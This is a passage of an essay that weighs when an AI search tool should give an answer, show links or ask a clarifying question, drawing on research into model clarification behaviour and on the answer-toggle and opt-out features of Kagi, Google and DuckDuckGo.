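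The calculation also ignores websites, which can lose a visit when a tool writes an answer. If every answer carries an extra penalty of 0.5 for harm to publishers, the threshold where links become a better guess than an answer falls from *p* = 0.4 to *p* = 0.3 in the original example. Southern (2026) reported in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google was rolling out an opt-out for site owners. The opt-out gives publishers a choice, but it doesn't make Google count their losses when it decides whether to answer a query.

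Horvitz's utilities measure what is good for the user, but a search company may have other interests. A long conversation might annoy the searcher but give the company a chance to show adverts. The same formula would work with the company's utilities, so a claim that a tool picks the best response on average doesn't mean much unless we know whose utilities it uses.

Finally, the tool has to estimate *p*, which search systems do imperfectly. If the true value is 0.5 but the tool estimates 0.2, it will write an answer with an expected loss of 1.5, when showing links would have had a loss of 1.

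Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is this unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A list of links is a reasonable equivalent in search because it leaves several interpretations of the query open.

### Showing links and an answer together

A tool with room on the screen can show both links and an answer. Suppose it puts a short answer below the links, and the extra scrolling and reading adds a penalty of 0.5 for everyone. With the original penalties, this mixed page is better than an answer alone when *p* is above 1/6 and better than links alone when *p* is below 3/4. It also has a lower penalty than asking the user a question.

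The mixed page is therefore the best option for most uncertain queries in this example. Allu and Kagan found that chat works better alongside filters, which gives the idea some support. But the penalty of 0.5 depends on the layout. If a long answer sits at the top, as in many AI Overviews, more of the penalty falls on people looking for sources, who may never reach the links.

Mixing results also has limits. A voice assistant can read out only one result at a time, and a tool that books tables can't book two restaurants because it is unsure which one the user wants. In those cases, asking the user a question is more useful.

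### Do models ask when they should?

A clarifying question is useful only if the reply could change the result. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) calls this "strategic clarification" and gives the example of someone in a room full of jackets who asks, "What size is that jacket?" The listener would naturally ask which one, but would have no reason to if all the jackets were the same size. Similarly, a search tool doesn't need to ask why someone wants Wallace's essay, because the link is the same whatever the reason.

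Language models seem to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Of the questions tested, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when asked to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

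Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more likely to treat a question as clear and even less likely to ask for clarification. But a page about one Annie doesn't show which Annie the person meant. The result is a bad sign for search tools, which nearly always retrieve pages before they write.

Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages models from showing uncertainty by rewarding replies that human raters find helpful, but they didn't test this explanation. The models also had instructions to answer, which is probably part of why they didn't ask clarifying questions more often. An answer can sometimes handle the ambiguity better than a question, for instance by naming all three actresses.

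The models were fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. *When to Ask, When to Answer* still described the same tendency in November 2026, but it relied on earlier studies. The ambiguities in AmbigQA were also all about meaning, not about whether the person wanted an answer or a page.

A company can't solve this just by making its model ask for clarification whenever it detects ambiguity. Most models in Su and Cardie's study also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, especially without the Wikipedia passages, so the tool would keep asking people unnecessary questions.

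A better approach is to make questions take less effort to deal with. Raycast, an app for launching programs and running commands, has an AI that can show a short multiple-choice question when a request is ambiguous. Raycast's *Quick AI* explains that the AI continues once the person picks an option. There is no setting to turn these questions off. LookOut's questions were easier to ignore, because the program withdrew if nobody replied after a while.

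A search tool could put the question beside the results, so that anyone who didn't need it could ignore it. If this reduced *c* from 1 to 0.5, asking would be better than giving only an answer or only links when *p* was between 1/6 and 3/4. A question like "Do you want the paper or an explanation?" takes very little effort to answer if it comes with two buttons.

### When clarification doesn't correct the answer

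Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Clarification Is Not Correction* that a person's reply often doesn't fix a misunderstanding if the model has already settled on an interpretation. The calculation so far has assumed that the reply does fix it.

In the paper's opening example, someone asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The person then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were written to impress a board.

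Lin and colleagues generated 290 tasks like this in writing, planning and coding, and wrote another 50 by hand. Each began with a vague request that a later message clarified. They ran 7,160 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the final output did what the person wanted and to score how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in it, which they call contamination.

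The order of the information affected success rates even when its content was equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarified version came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous version came first. For Flash, success fell from 55.4% to 45.7%.

Coding had the most contamination, with an average score of 0.256 compared with 0.125 for writing. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged 93.5% of the corrections but changed their work in only 86.4%. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, where it is harder to remove than a sentence in a memo. A search answer is more like a memo, so the problem may be milder in search.

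In a smaller experiment, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its work from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. They also compared four ways of handling an ambiguous request:

| What the model did | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| Listed its assumptions | 27.3% | 0.82 |
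| Asked first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Resolved the uncertainty, then started from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

Asking first kept the model from committing to a wrong reading, but some contamination remained until the model also rebuilt the answer. Only 200 of the 7,160 trials were for interventions and extra experiments, so these remedies had little testing. One of the tested models was also the judge, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the order effect could come from the models' general sensitivity to where information appears. They don't claim that a simple instruction would solve the problem.

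None of the tasks was a web search, but AI Mode could have similar trouble because a follow-up question asked from an AI Overview keeps the context of the original search. This is convenient if Google interpreted the first query correctly. But if it took "consider the lobster" as a request for thoughts about lobsters, a person who adds "I meant the essay" might get a reply about the essay that still spends a paragraph on lobsters.

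On a traditional results page, someone can correct a misunderstanding by typing a new query, and the system has no earlier answer to revise. A conversational search tool could similarly treat a correction as a new search, keeping the person's words and dropping its own first answer.

### Showing the guess and a way back

A tool can also show people how it interpreted their query before they have to correct it. Search engines already do this with spelling corrections. If someone searches for the title of Ioannidis's paper, the notice might read "Showing an explanation. Find the paper instead", with a link in the second sentence.

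This should help people who wouldn't otherwise notice the misreading. Lin and colleagues' results are only partly encouraging, because listing assumptions reduced wrong commitments by less than a third. The link matters more than the notice, and it should run a new search for the paper instead of asking the model to revise its explanation.

People would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every query. A notice makes most sense when the tool has changed the form of the result, or when a second reading of the query is nearly as likely as the one the tool chose.

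### Answers only on request

Kagi, the smaller search engine that defined "disregard" correctly, mostly shows links unless people ask for an answer. According to Kagi's *Quick Answer*, they can get a written summary by pressing a button, pressing "q" after the results load, or ending a query with a question mark. They can also turn off the question mark shortcut.

The question mark is a good signal because it takes one keystroke and people rarely add it by accident. But someone looking for the novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* might type the exact title and get a summary.

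Kagi's *Faster and more accurate instant answers and we got a Wikipedia page* (February 2024) announced that queries starting with "what", "where", "who", "which", "when" or "how" would also trigger an answer. This rule guesses from the first word, so it would treat "where the wild things are" as a question even if the user was looking for the book.

After complaints, Kagi promised to roll back some of the automation. But if a search tool waits for people to ask for an answer, those who would benefit most might never find out that they can. Most of the users in the conversations mentioned in *Option to disable quick answers*, a discussion on Kagi's feedback site, had never noticed the Quick Answer link, including some who were very good with technology.

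In the search calculation, this means *b* is small for people who know about the button and much larger for everyone else. Kagi's account is an impression from talking to its own customers, so it can't show how many people on Google would miss a similar button. It does suggest that a button should be prominent, perhaps with a short introduction for first-time users.

Kagi has since made answers easier to turn off or hide. Kagi's *Changelog* (2026) records a setting, added in July, that turns off all AI features in search. According to the entry for 5 November, people can also hide a Quick Answer by clicking its button again, which is almost exactly the one-click override in the calculation. DuckDuckGo similarly promises in *Optional AI* that people can turn off or reduce every AI feature.

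These permanent settings suit people who never want an AI answer, while the question mark lets users choose between links and an answer for each search.

### Google's Web filter

Google doesn't let people turn off AI Overviews. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls them a core feature of Search and recommends the Web filter, which people can choose after searching to see only text-based links. Google launched the filter in May 2024, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Filter Goes Live To Show Just Text Links* (2024) reported.

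Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said the filter was partly for people "looking for longer-form text documents", according to Tech.co. Those people are making source-seeking queries. But the filter applies only to the current search, and people may have to open the "More" menu to find it. It therefore does less than a visible button would to help people who get an answer they didn't want.

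*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) explains how to make the filter the default in Chrome by adding a custom search engine with a special code in its address. With this setup, Corbett lost top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the calculator in the search bar, and got fewer search suggestions. So someone who only wants to avoid written answers also loses several unrelated features.

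Adding "-ai" to a query is quicker and also removes the AI Overview, according to Corbett. But the minus sign makes Google leave out results containing that word, so it's a poor choice for a search about AI.

Some people go to this trouble anyway. A browser extension that opens Google searches in the Web view has 50,000 users, according to Chrome Web Store's *&udm=14*, and the Firefox version, Baylor's *&udm=14*, lists 9,938 users. These numbers are tiny compared with Google's total audience, but they leave out anyone who changes the browser setting or picks the filter by hand. We can also learn little from them about people who want plain links only occasionally.

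An unofficial override can also stop working. Ernie Smith, who built a website that sends searches to the Web view, warned in *Could &udm=14 Break?* (2025) that Google might put AI content in that view too. Corbett was still recommending the filter in October 2026.

The dispute over the lack of an off switch grew in November, when Google faced criticism over its policy for schools. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that schools banning Google's AI would lose access to its search engine. Google replied that it was giving schools more choice and that its AI features would guide students through problems step by step. Such guidance doesn't help a student who just wants links, though it might be better for homework than a finished answer.

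*LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Los Angeles Unified got around the policy by disabling AI Overviews with a third-party filter. A school may have good reasons to make that choice for its students. For adults, blocking every summary would have the same weakness as showing one for every query, because neither lets the person choose for each search.
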